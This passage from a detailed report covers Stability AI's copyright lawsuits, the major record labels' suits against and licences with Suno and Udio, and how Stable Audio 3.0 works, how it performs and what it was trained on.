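Getty argued that making the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright, because training involves copying pictures, and that the finished model was therefore an infringing copy when it arrived in the UK. The judge rejected that conclusion. She accepted that exposure to copyrighted works changes a model's weights, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that the finished weights do not contain the pictures. Her judgment, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes the weights as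 "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Getty won several of the other arguments. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge found evidence of Getty's pictures in the training data. She also treated downloading the model's weights in the UK as importation, and found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have had reason to know it. The company's staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

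Getty's one victory was over its watermark, the name a picture library prints across a preview. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a distorted version of it. Customers who see a company's name on a picture may assume the company was involved, and trademark law exists partly to prevent that mistake. The judge found infringement only for versions 1.x and 2.x, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability AI argued that most users would throw such a picture away, but she refused it permission to appeal.

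The trademark ruling has little effect on what Stability AI sells now, because the company had retired all the model versions involved by December 2025. Retiring them doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded or cancel any liability for what the company did earlier.

By then, each side had spent more than £7 million on the case, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Stability AI's spending equals more than a third of the £19.05 million in cash its British company held at the end of 2024. The judge considered Stability AI the overall winner so far, which would ordinarily help it recover some of its costs.

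### What the Court of Appeal can change

The judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she said no court had considered for an AI model. Getty was due to argue it in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. English appeal judges often take weeks or months to rule.

The appeal cannot revive the claims about training and outputs. But Getty already has findings in its favour on importation and knowledge, so winning on this point would bring it much closer to establishing liability. The result would also matter to every company that trains a model abroad on unlicensed work and lets people in the UK download it.

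Stable Audio is less exposed to Getty's argument, even though some versions have open weights. The argument only works if making the model in the UK would have been illegal. Making Stable Audio there would not have been illegal if the owners of the music gave permission that covers the training.

### Getty's case in the United States

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Mrs Justice Smith remarked that Getty might be able to sue over training in the place where it happened. Getty was already doing so, having first sued in Delaware and later moved the case to Northern California. It alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs.

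On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of that case. Getty's claims for copyright infringement, trademark infringement, trademark dilution and unfair competition can all proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Dilution means weakening a famous name, whether or not anyone is confused. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so Getty still has to prove them.

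Thompson dismissed one claim, about the watermarks. US law forbids attaching false copyright information to a work, but only if the person intends to help or hide infringement. Getty's own complaint described the distorted watermarks as an accidental result of training. This made it hard to argue that Stability AI added them on purpose, though Getty may rewrite the claim and try again, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026) explains.

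### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and several other artists sued Stability AI, the image generator Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. They later added Runway, which had released version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. They want to sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a win could cover far more people than the artists named in the suit.

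The artists' simplest claim concerns the copying needed for training. Andersen said Stability AI had used five billion pictures from the internet, and she had found her own work by searching the training data. According to the law firm Finnegan, Judge William Orrick held in 2023 that this was enough for a direct infringement claim against Stability AI to go ahead.

The artists added more ambitious claims, and in August 2024 Orrick let them proceed too. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) describes two that depend on what is inside the model:

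- Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy, because it contains the artists' works in some form.
- Stability AI distributes those works whenever it distributes the model.

Orrick held that storing the works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" would not by itself defeat either claim. He was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, whereas Mrs Justice Smith reached the High Court's seemingly opposite ruling after a trial.

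The artists will find it hard to prove that the model contains everything it trained on. A four-gigabyte file holding five billion pictures would have less than one byte for each, and a single letter takes about one byte. But models do memorise some works, so the artists have a better chance with specific pictures that they can get the model to reproduce.

The artists also accuse Stability AI of induced infringement, which means encouraging other people to infringe, as in the Grokster case. The Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* after Orrick's ruling, so the artists will now need evidence that Stability AI promoted Stable Diffusion for copying protected work or designed it for that purpose.

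In early 2026 Andersen asked for more time, and Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit the 1st filed v AI companies gets pushed* (2026). Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Stability AI could use it to argue that its training was fair use, as it told the Copyright Office in 2023.

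Other courts have started to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports an autumn ruling against Ross, which had trained a legal research tool on another company's editorial work. The ruling weakens the fair use defence but does not settle the question for Stable Diffusion. Ross's tool found relevant passages in court opinions, whereas Stable Diffusion makes new images, so Stability AI has a better argument that its use was transformative.

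### The new suit over car photographs

Evox Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in 2026. It says they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. At the end of August, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) listed the case as before Judge Snyder, along with separate Evox suits against Google and Midjourney.

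A US court can award at least $750 per infringed work without proof of financial loss if the work was registered with the Copyright Office in time. If Evox had registered all 100,000 photographs separately and won on every one, the minimum would be $75 million, almost exactly what Stability AI raised in August 2026. Stability AI could owe far less, because a court may count a collection of photographs as one work, and Evox may lose.

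### Older image models and newer music models

Stability AI's legal risk comes mostly from images it used without permission. Its music models carry much less risk. The record companies brought their AI music suits against Suno and Udio, and the one musician discussed here who sued over Stable Audio lost because a contract covered the use. Some risk remains if a music supplier licensed recordings it had no right to license. Outsiders cannot easily judge that risk for the later models because Stability AI has not named all its suppliers.

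Stability AI's music business is not legally protected from claims against its image business. If the company has to pay Getty or the artists, it may have less to spend on Stable Audio. The 2024 rescue did not remove this risk, because the suppliers could not give up photographers' and illustrators' claims.

The lawsuits leave Stability AI with conflicting interests. As a defendant, it needs courts to accept unlicensed training, but its licensed music business would gain if they rejected the practice, because competitors that had copied music without permission would then have to pay for it or start again.

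### Whether investors and partners have protection

Nothing made public shows that Stability AI has given its new investors or partners special protection from the older claims. Shareholders are not ordinarily liable for a company's debts, so Universal, Sony and Warner would not have to pay any damages awarded to Getty merely because they own shares. A large award could, however, make those shares worth much less.

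Partners that build products on the disputed models can be sued too, as DeviantArt and Midjourney were when the artists sued Stability AI. This matters more to Electronic Arts and WPP, which work with Stability AI on images, than to a record company that helps develop a music plugin. Electronic Arts' and WPP's contracts may include an indemnity, a promise by Stability AI to cover their legal costs and damages. Such promises are common in business software, but Stability AI could honor one only to the extent it had money left after dealing with the claims against itself.

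## How the record companies went from suing AI music firms to working with them, 2024 to 2026

On 24 June 2024, the day before Stability AI announced its new management, the three major record companies sued two other AI companies, Suno and Udio, whose services turn a typed request into a finished song, usually with vocals. The Recording Industry Association of America coordinated the suits, which were filed against Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. By the end of November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both companies. Universal and Warner had also announced partnerships with Stability AI, which the majors had never sued.

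### What the majors alleged

The major record companies alleged that Suno and Udio had copied their recordings without permission to train their models. Their complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringes wilfully, so Suno could have owed about $84 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

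In August 2024 Suno admitted to the court that it had trained on nearly every decent-quality music file available on the open internet. It argued that this was fair use because the copying happens out of public view and leads to new songs that infringe nobody's copyright. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* points out that Suno and Udio use the same lawyers and the same phrase, "quintessential fair use".

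The majors reply that the generated songs compete with the recordings the models trained on, which is the argument Newton-Rex made when he left Stability AI. Their case against Suno is about the copies it made for training. They do not currently allege that any song Suno generates infringes their recordings, which would be hard to prove because US law lets anybody imitate the sound of a recording as long as they don't copy the recording itself.

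Suno relies on two rulings about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found that training was transformative. The judge in the Anthropic case gave weight to the fact that the model's output did not resemble the books. A Suno pop song is a closer substitute for a Universal one, so those rulings may not help Suno much. The major labels can cite the September 2026 appeals ruling against Ross, the legal research company, although Ross's product did not generate anything like a song. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) notes that the RIAA had backed the winning side.

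Suno also accuses the major labels of copyright misuse, alleging that they are trying to "extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. If a court agreed, it could refuse to enforce their copyrights. The Ninth Circuit rejected Napster's misuse defence in 2001.

### The licences of late 2025

Universal settled with Udio at the end of October 2025, and three more sets of agreements followed within a month. Their published terms differ on what users can do with the songs they make:

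| Agreement | What the models may train on | Can users take songs away? | Do artists opt in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Licensed music, including Universal's | No | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Warner and Udio | Licensed music, including Warner's | Presumably not, since it is the same service | Warner's general policy is an opt-in for names, voices and compositions in new songs |
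| All three majors and Klay | Licensed music only | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warner and Suno | Licensed music, including Warner's | Yes, up to a limit | Yes, for names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new songs |

Both Udio agreements cover recordings and compositions. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would pay a settlement and open a new subscription service in 2026. Until then, Udio's existing product would continue inside a "walled garden", where users could play and share songs on Udio but not download them. In July 2026 Udio hired BuyDRM to add copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

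A walled garden protects the majors' streaming income. Services such as Spotify generally divide a pool of money according to each recording's share of plays. If AI songs took 5 per cent of plays, a singer who would have earned $1,000 from her recordings would earn $950, and her label would lose the same proportion. A song that cannot leave Udio earns nothing from Spotify's pool, although it may still take up some of the listener's time.

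Warner accepted a weaker restriction from Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that only paying users could download songs, up to a monthly limit. When Suno introduced the limits on 3 September 2026, it allowed 20 downloads a month on its $8 plan and 60 on its $24 plan, or 40 cents a song on either. It also gave free users seven downloads in total, although it had originally said they would get none.

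Subscribers can still download a great deal of music under these limits. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If each had only the smaller allowance, together they could download 40 million songs a month. Suno's chief executive also promised unlimited downloads in Suno Studio, its tool for more advanced users (Shulman, in *A new chapter in music creation*).

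Warner's artists can opt in to letting fans use their names, voices or compositions in new songs. The published list does not include their recordings or mention training, so the announcement gives artists no way to keep their albums out of the training data, though their own contracts may. Suno's later deal with Believe, a music distributor, seems to give artists more choice, because Axios reported that Suno was adding music from "participating" artists.

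Klay, a start-up that sought licences before launching, is the only one of these music generators with permission from all three majors. Universal signed first, and Sony and Warner had followed by late November 2025. Klay planned a subscription service for reworking existing songs. Sony had not settled with Suno or Udio, but its agreement with Klay suggests that it would accept AI music from companies that asked permission first.

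Suno released its first licensed models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older ones. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said Suno had trained v6 from scratch without data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reported a note in which Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told his staff that the company's other AI partners, including Udio, Klay and Stability AI, had not yet launched their services.

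### The suits that continued

Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno. In May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the original 560, after Audible Magic, the company that screens uploads to Stable Audio, had matched them to Suno's training data. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August because the extra works would delay a ruling on fair use, but he noted that the companies could file a separate suit. They did so on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

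Investors had valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, and the original $84 million was less than 2 per cent of that. At $150,000 a recording, the new suit could cost it $9 billion. Suno says that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the award to $200 a recording, or about $12 million. Courts rarely have such a wide range to choose from, and the uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle before the court decides.

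The new suit also challenges v6. Suno generates two versions of each song a user requests, and it says v6 was trained partly on which version people preferred. Universal and Sony object that people were choosing between songs from models trained on copied recordings. They call v6 the fruit of a poisonous tree, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*. US courts use that phrase for evidence that police found through an illegal search. This claim seems harder to win than the one about the older models. If the songs Suno generated did not infringe, Universal and Sony will have to explain why training on people's choices between those songs did.

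Judge Saylor let Universal and Sony add a claim about how Suno obtained its recordings. They say Suno got around the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to hide the address of each video's file. Suno admits that it took audio from YouTube with a free program called YT-DLP, but argues that the law bans bypassing controls on access to a work, not controls on copying, and that anyone can access a YouTube video. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* puts the maximum award at $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

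Suno's lawyers called this claim a "gambit" to get around fair use. Suno might win on fair use and still owe damages on it. The maximum would be about $150 million if Suno broke the cipher once for every recording in the second suit.

On 30 October 2026 Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The same day, Saylor moved the deadline for motions that could decide the first case from 9 April to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

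Sony has taken much the same course against Udio. In June 2026, a New York judge refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in its case. Sony filed a second suit the following month (Moon, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, 2026).

Suno's licences with record companies have not protected it from claims by songwriters and publishers. GEMA, which collects their royalties in Germany, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. SOCAN, its Canadian counterpart, sued in September. The American publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and another publisher, Reservoir, sued in October over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and others, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). An AI company that starts with unlicensed data may have to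 settle with many rights owners, even after it replaces the model.

### What Universal and Warner agreed with Stability AI

The agreements with Stability AI settled no lawsuit and required no product to change. The two announcements promise similar things:

| | Universal, 30 October 2025 | Warner, 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study artists' needs and possible technical approaches together | Work directly with artists to learn how they use new technology |
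| Products | Professional tools for artists, producers and songwriters | Professional tools for experimenting, composing and producing |
| Models | "Responsibly trained", leading to "fully licensed" tools | "Ethically trained" |
| Money | No terms | "New pathways for revenue", with no terms |
| Permission to train on the major's music | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Stability AI said its research and product teams would explore "new recording and composition concepts" with Universal's artists and give priority to their feedback. Their feedback could improve a tool considerably without any new training data. For example, if several producers complain that they cannot change one note in a generated bass line, the researchers could work on note editing next. Stability AI's (2025) announcement about Warner is shorter and less specific about research.

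Neither company named a product or a release date. The announcements also leave out who will own the results and whether Stability AI may train on recordings that artists make while testing its tools. They include no exclusivity terms, so Universal and Warner appear free to help Stability AI's competitors.

The most important omission from the Stability AI deals is a catalogue licence, and the timing of the announcements makes it look deliberate. Universal announced its Udio and Stability AI agreements within 24 hours of each other, as the law firm Manatt points out in *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. The Udio announcement refers to "new license agreements for recorded music and publishing", while the Stability AI announcement calls the agreement a "strategic alliance". Warner announced its Stability AI partnership about an hour before its Udio licence,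 so both majors were clearly willing to announce a licence when they had granted one.

In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced another AI deal, a "multi-year licensing agreement" with the audio company ElevenLabs. By then Universal had been Stability AI's partner for more than ten months but had announced no comparable agreement with it.

Universal and Stability AI said their tools would be "fully licensed". That could mean the models will train on Universal's music, but Stability AI already described Stable Audio as trained only on licensed data, so the tools could fit that description without using any of Universal's recordings. Tech.eu reported that Warner would help build models from its catalogue, but nothing in the Warner announcement supports this.

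Kyncl's note to staff in September 2026 is stronger evidence of a licence, though not enough to conclude that one exists. He listed Stability AI with Spotify, Udio and Klay as partners that would launch services for fans to "remix and interact with music they know and love". Stability AI would need a licence to offer remixes of Warner's hits, and it may have signed one without announcing it or be negotiating one. But Kyncl was describing several companies in one sentence, and his description poorly fits the professional tools that Warner and Stability AI had announced.

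Sony, which still has no comparable partnership, became a shareholder in August 2026 while suing both Suno and Udio.

### The majors' reasons and the sceptical view

The majors say they are acting for musicians. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said the Udio agreements showed a commitment to "do what's right by our artists and songwriters". Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, said Universal would "only consider advancing AI tools and products based on models that are trained responsibly". Carletta Higginson, his counterpart at Warner, said the Stability AI partnership would help in "safeguarding the rights and integrity of music creators".

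Kyncl was more openly commercial about Suno. He said Warner had "seized this opportunity" to shape models that bring in more revenue, with Suno "rapidly scaling, both in users and monetization". He later told his staff that licensing was Warner's "most effective lever" for protecting artists, though he still wanted lawsuits and new laws. Warner and Sony had sued Anthropic the month before. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) described such licences as a way to turn the targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

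A sceptic would say the majors are trying to control a market they cannot stop. Kyncl comes close to admitting this in his reasoning, and Suno's growth supports it. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and at more than twice that seven months later, while the majors' original suit was still unresolved. Warner got Suno to retire its old models and limit downloads, which it could not have done by ignoring the company.

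But Universal and Sony brought a second suit that could bankrupt Suno, so they clearly do not believe it is unstoppable. The majors also made different choices. Universal got Udio to agree to a walled garden and has not settled with Suno, which lets songs leave its platform. That is consistent with Universal insisting on tighter control, though the obstacle may be price. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026), a weak source, cites a report that talks between Universal and Suno had stalled over fees and equity.

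Uncertainty over fair use gives both companies another reason to sign. If Suno wins in court, AI companies may not need permission to train on recordings, and Warner will already have been paid for that permission. The deal also protects Suno if it loses, because it will have at least one major label on its side and a model that does not depend on the disputed data. Suno would still want Warner's help if it won, because a fair use ruling on training would not let it sell songs in a living star's voice. Brody told Axios that it was wrong to see the partnership as "a deal about the data". That fits the business case, but it also suits Suno, which is arguing in court that it never needed permission for the data.

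Protecting artists and controlling the market are often the same thing. A limit on downloads protects a singer's share of the streaming pool as well as her label's. Their interests diverge when the label decides whether to license her recordings and how to divide the money. Irving Azoff, the artist manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, said after the Universal–Udio settlement that "everyone talks about ‘partnership,’ but artists end up on the sidelines with scraps", according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement*. The published terms give him grounds for concern, because they mention new revenue for artists but no percentages, and Warner's opt-in doesn't cover training. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings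 to two AI companies without paying the players, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

The sceptical view fits the Stability AI agreements less well. A producer has to be able to export a generated drum track and use it on a record, so a professional tool would be useless as a walled garden. The majors also have less to fear from a tool that helps their own artists finish songs than from a service that lets millions of other people release them. They could help shape Stability AI's products without giving up much, while still withholding their catalogues.

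The agreements gave Stability AI two famous partners, but not their exclusive help. In September 2026, Universal also agreed to develop audio tools for artists and songwriters with ElevenLabs, the same kind of product it had agreed to develop with Stability AI. ElevenLabs (2026) described the deal as covering both licensing and product development.

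## Stable Audio 3.0: how it works, what it was trained on and how it performs

Six months after announcing its partnership with Warner, Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four models that generate music and sound effects. Anyone can download three of them, while the largest is for paying customers, according to Marshall's *Meet Stable Audio 3.0* (2026), the company's announcement of 20 May.

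| Model | Weights in the generating network | Longest clip | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFX | 459 million | 2 minutes | Sound effects | Free download |
| Small | 459 million | 2 minutes | Music | Free download |
| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Both | Free download |
| Large | 2.7 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Both | Paid |

Customers can use Large through Stability AI's API, through its partner fal.ai or on their own servers, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*.

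None of the four models can sing lyrics. Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet*, a review published at the launch, calls this the main catch. Stability AI's product page, *Stable Audio 3.0*, includes a sample prompt for video game music with a chanting choir, so the models may produce voice-like sounds, as version 2.0 did. But the researchers designed and tested them for instrumental music. This matters little to a producer who already has a singer, but someone who wants a finished pop song would need Suno or a similar service.

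### A new way to compress sound

The first Stable Audio represented each second of stereo with 43 time steps of 64 numbers. Version 3.0 uses about 10.8 steps of 256 numbers. Both come to 2,756 numbers a second, but 3.0 has a quarter as many steps, which cuts the transformer's comparisons to a sixteenth. A clip of 6 minutes 20 seconds takes about 4,100 steps, while the research version of 2.0 needed about 6,100 for 4 minutes 45 seconds.

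Each step now has to describe a longer stretch of sound, which could make the music harder to generate. A separate paper, *SAME* (Julian Parker, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers changed the autoencoder's training to deal with this. Earlier autoencoders only had to rebuild recordings accurately. This one also had to encode them so that a very simple formula could recover the pitches and the left-right balance from the encoded numbers. A small diffusion model was trained at the same time to generate the compressed music, and its errors were used to adjust the autoencoder. Another network checked whether a compressed recording, the original sound and the written description belonged together.

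In short trial runs, adding the pitch, balance and matching tasks raised an automatic score for the quality of generated music from 3.34 to 3.87. The researchers accepted slightly less accurate rebuilt recordings in exchange for music that was easier to generate.

Twelve listeners then rated rebuilt excerpts on a scale of 0 to 100. The autoencoder in Medium and Large scored 82, compared with 73 for the one in Stable Audio Open and 98 for the untouched originals. The cut-down version in the Small models scored 66. The ratings varied a lot, and the averages come from just 36 trials, but they suggest that the Small models lose noticeable quality before they generate anything.

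### Shorter clips and fewer steps

Like the first Stable Audio, version 2.5 always generated its full length (190 seconds) and padded short clips with silence. When the researchers made it generate only 20 seconds, the results were much less like real music.

Stable Audio 3.0 can generate just the length requested, plus six seconds of silence so that the piece has room to end. The researchers trained it on recordings of many lengths and often added a few seconds of silence at the end, which taught it to finish cleanly. The time saved by generating shorter clips hardly matters on an Nvidia H200, an expensive data-centre chip, where Medium takes 0.62 seconds for a 20-second clip and 1.31 seconds for the longest one. It matters more on a laptop. Small takes 0.7 seconds to make a five-second sound and 5.9 seconds to make two minutes of music using only a MacBook Pro M4's main processor.

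The basic version of each model needs 50 noise-removal steps. *Stable Audio 3*, the main technical paper, describes two further stages of training that reduce this to eight. In the first stage, one copy of the model generates music in 15 steps, using classifier-free guidance. A second copy learns to go directly from any point in that process to the finished result. It also learns to reproduce the effect of the guidance, so it no longer has to make every prediction twice. The second stage trains the model against a discriminator, much as Novack and colleagues did in 2025.

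The finished model can generate a clip in one jump, but the result is poor. It does better by predicting the whole clip, mixing in some fresh noise and predicting again, with less noise each time. The new noise partly covers any early mistakes, so later predictions can correct them. For two minutes of music, Medium's results were:

| Version | Steps | Time on an H200 | Distance from real music (lower is better) |
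|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | 3.87 seconds | 0.143 |
| Finished | 1 | 0.27 seconds | 0.258 |
| Finished | 8 | 0.78 seconds | 0.107 |

The extra training therefore made Medium about five times faster and also improved its music, at least on this measure.

### Replacing eight bars of a track

Suppose a producer has a three-minute instrumental at 120 beats per minute and dislikes bars 33 to 40. With four beats to the bar, each bar lasts two seconds, so the passage runs from 1:04 to 1:20. Medium can replace it by inpainting, which means filling a gap in existing audio:

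1. The autoencoder compresses the whole track into 1,938 time steps.
2. The software makes a mask, which marks each step with a 1 to keep it or a 0 to replace it. About 172 steps get a 0, and the software blanks them out.
3. The producer types a prompt, such as "TrackType: Music, VocalType: Instrumental, funk, clavinet, 120 BPM". The researchers recommend starting with those two labels because they improve the results significantly.
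4. The network starts from random noise and makes its eight predictions. Each time it receives the prompt, the mask and the music on both sides of the gap, so the new bars can continue the earlier groove and lead into what follows.
5. The decoder turns the result back into sound. On an H200 the generation should take a little under a second.

Each time step lasts about 93 milliseconds, so the edge of the gap can miss the bar line by up to 46 milliseconds. That is enough to cut into the start of a drum hit, so a well-made plugin would need to hide the join.

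The same method can extend a piece. The mask keeps the opening and blanks out everything after it, and the model continues from there. Small can do both, but only on tracks of up to two minutes.

Inpainting replaces everything playing during the eight bars, so if the producer dislikes only the bass line, she loses the drums and piano too. She could load the bass track on its own, but then the model couldn't fit the new bass line to the other instruments. The researchers did not try to build a model that edits on instructions such as "replace the bass", because that usually requires training recordings split into separate instruments. Stable Audio 3.0 therefore cannot yet change one instrument inside a finished mix, which is a real gap in a tool for professionals. Akkaraju's plan for film depended on the same kind of edit, changing the waves and leaving the ship alone.

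The researchers tested edits by replacing between 2 and 20 per cent of two-minute tracks. Medium's edits had a distance score of 0.046, against 0.100 for Small's, and the researchers noticed rougher joins in Small's. Continuations scored worse than repairs, probably because the model has music on only one side to guide it. The researchers published no listener ratings for the edits and no comparison with another company's editor.

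A little outside evidence comes from *MusicFlux* (2026), a November paper on a competing model that used Small as its state-of-the-art comparison. On an automatic measure for filling gaps and extending clips, Small scored 0.825 and real recordings scored 0.883. The paper tested the basic version of Small, without the later training, so the finished version may do better.

### Training a model on one's own music

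LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to adapt a model to a particular style. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is:

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

Here *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, and *s* sets how strongly they affect the result. Medium uses some tables that are at least 1,536 by 1,536, a size that holds about 2.4 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 49,000 numbers, or 2 per cent as many.

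A producer could train a LoRA on a few hundred of her own beats and get new ones in a similar style. According to the *Stable Audio 3* code page, users can also combine several LoRAs and adjust them while the model is running. Stability AI had not published instructions for this before. It also offers to help larger customers with the training.

This may be the most useful feature for a record company, which could adapt Medium to one consenting artist's recordings on its own computers, without handing the recordings to Stability AI. But it also weakens any promise about licensed data, because such a promise covers only the music that Stability AI used. Somebody else could train a LoRA on a star's albums without permission, and Stability AI would have no way to know.

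### How the music scored

The researchers compared their models with two open-weight competitors and with Stable Audio 2.5. Each generated two-minute instrumentals from descriptions in the Song Describer Dataset, a public collection of music with captions written by people. Fourteen listeners rated clips out of 5:

| Model | Sound quality | Match to prompt | Musicality | Distance from real music | Seconds to generate |
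|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.293 | 3.88 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 0.193 | 6.23 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 0.106 | 0.85 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 | 0.145 | 0.45 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 0.107 | 0.78 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 | 0.101 | 0.81 |

Medium and Large clearly did better than the two competitors, but their improvement over version 2.5 is less certain. Every average is a multiple of 0.05, as expected if each model received 20 ratings. With so few ratings, and as much disagreement as the researchers report, Medium's lead of 0.30 over version 2.5 in sound quality could easily be chance. Large's lead of 0.60 in musicality is less likely to be. Version 2.5 matched the prompts at least as well as Medium or Large.

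Large was no better than Medium overall. It scored slightly higher for musicality and lower on the other two ratings, but the differences are too small to mean much. This is awkward for Stability AI because people can download Medium. The company had the same problem with Stable Diffusion, although this time its licence requires bigger businesses to pay for either model.

The competing models were also fairly easy to beat. ACE-Step and DiffRhythm make songs with vocals, but the researchers restricted them to instrumentals to match their own models. They did not test Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs, so the results don't show how Stable Audio 3.0 compares with these commercial services.

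*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends testing generated music differently, by having listeners hear two clips and choose the better one. It also warns against relying on an automatic judge if the model was trained to score well with one. The warning applies here because part of the training rewarded the models when an automatic judge found that their output matched the prompt, and the researchers then scored them with a similar judge. The listeners' ratings are a useful check, but only for the two-minute clips.

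For five-second sound effects, Medium scored 3.65 for quality, compared with 3.45 for Woosh Flow, the strongest competitor. The gap was much wider on the automatic measure, but the researchers think that measure underrated Woosh Flow, whose clips cover a narrower range of frequencies.

### Long pieces and awkward keys

Stability AI advertised tracks of more than six minutes, but the models are weakest at that length. Medium's automatic score for matching the prompt fell from 0.390 at two minutes to 0.275 at 6 minutes 20 seconds, and Large's fell by about the same amount. The likely reason, which the researchers found by listening, is that most of the long recordings in the training data are ambient or classical, so a request for six minutes of techno may produce something closer to ambient music. Dubspot's review praised the long tracks as coherent, but a track can be coherent without matching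 the prompt.

*MusicLayout* (2026), a paper on planning the structure of a piece, uses Medium for comparison partly because the model can generate several minutes of music in one go.

A musician who needs a part for an existing song also needs it in the right key. *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (2026) tested this by naming a key in the prompt and checking the result. Stable Audio 3 got D minor right every time, D major 94 per cent of the time and C major 88 per cent, but B-flat minor only 19 per cent and A-flat minor 13 per cent. The figures suggest about 16 clips for each key, so small differences could be chance, but the gap between D minor and A-flat minor is unlikely to be. The training data may have few recordings labelled with the keys it usually missed. A producer could generate a part in a nearby key and shift its pitch, though a large shift tends to sound unnatural.

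### Running it on ordinary computers

Small needs at most 2.4 gigabytes of graphics memory and Medium about 6.5, so Medium fits on a common gaming card such as an RTX 4060. Apple's CoreML software roughly halves the time Small takes to generate two minutes of music on the MacBook, to 3.1 seconds. Nvidia's TensorRT software cuts the time Medium takes to generate its longest clip on the H200 from 1.31 seconds to 0.43.

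The researchers tested Small but not Medium on the MacBook, so their statement that the models take less than a few seconds on a MacBook applies only to Small. They gave memory figures but no speeds for gaming cards. The listeners rated Small's music no higher than ACE-Step's for sound quality or musicality. A musician can run Small on a laptop quickly, privately and without a subscription, but it doesn't match the quality of the larger models.

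### Where the recordings came from

The training data contains 1,278,902 recordings from two sources, as Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3 Medium*, the model's information page, sets out:

| Source | Recordings | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx | 806,284 | Licence from the music library |
| Freesound | 266,324 | CC0, which gives up all rights as far as the law allows |
| Freesound | 194,840 | Creative Commons, with credit required |
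| Freesound | 11,454 | Creative Commons Sampling+ |

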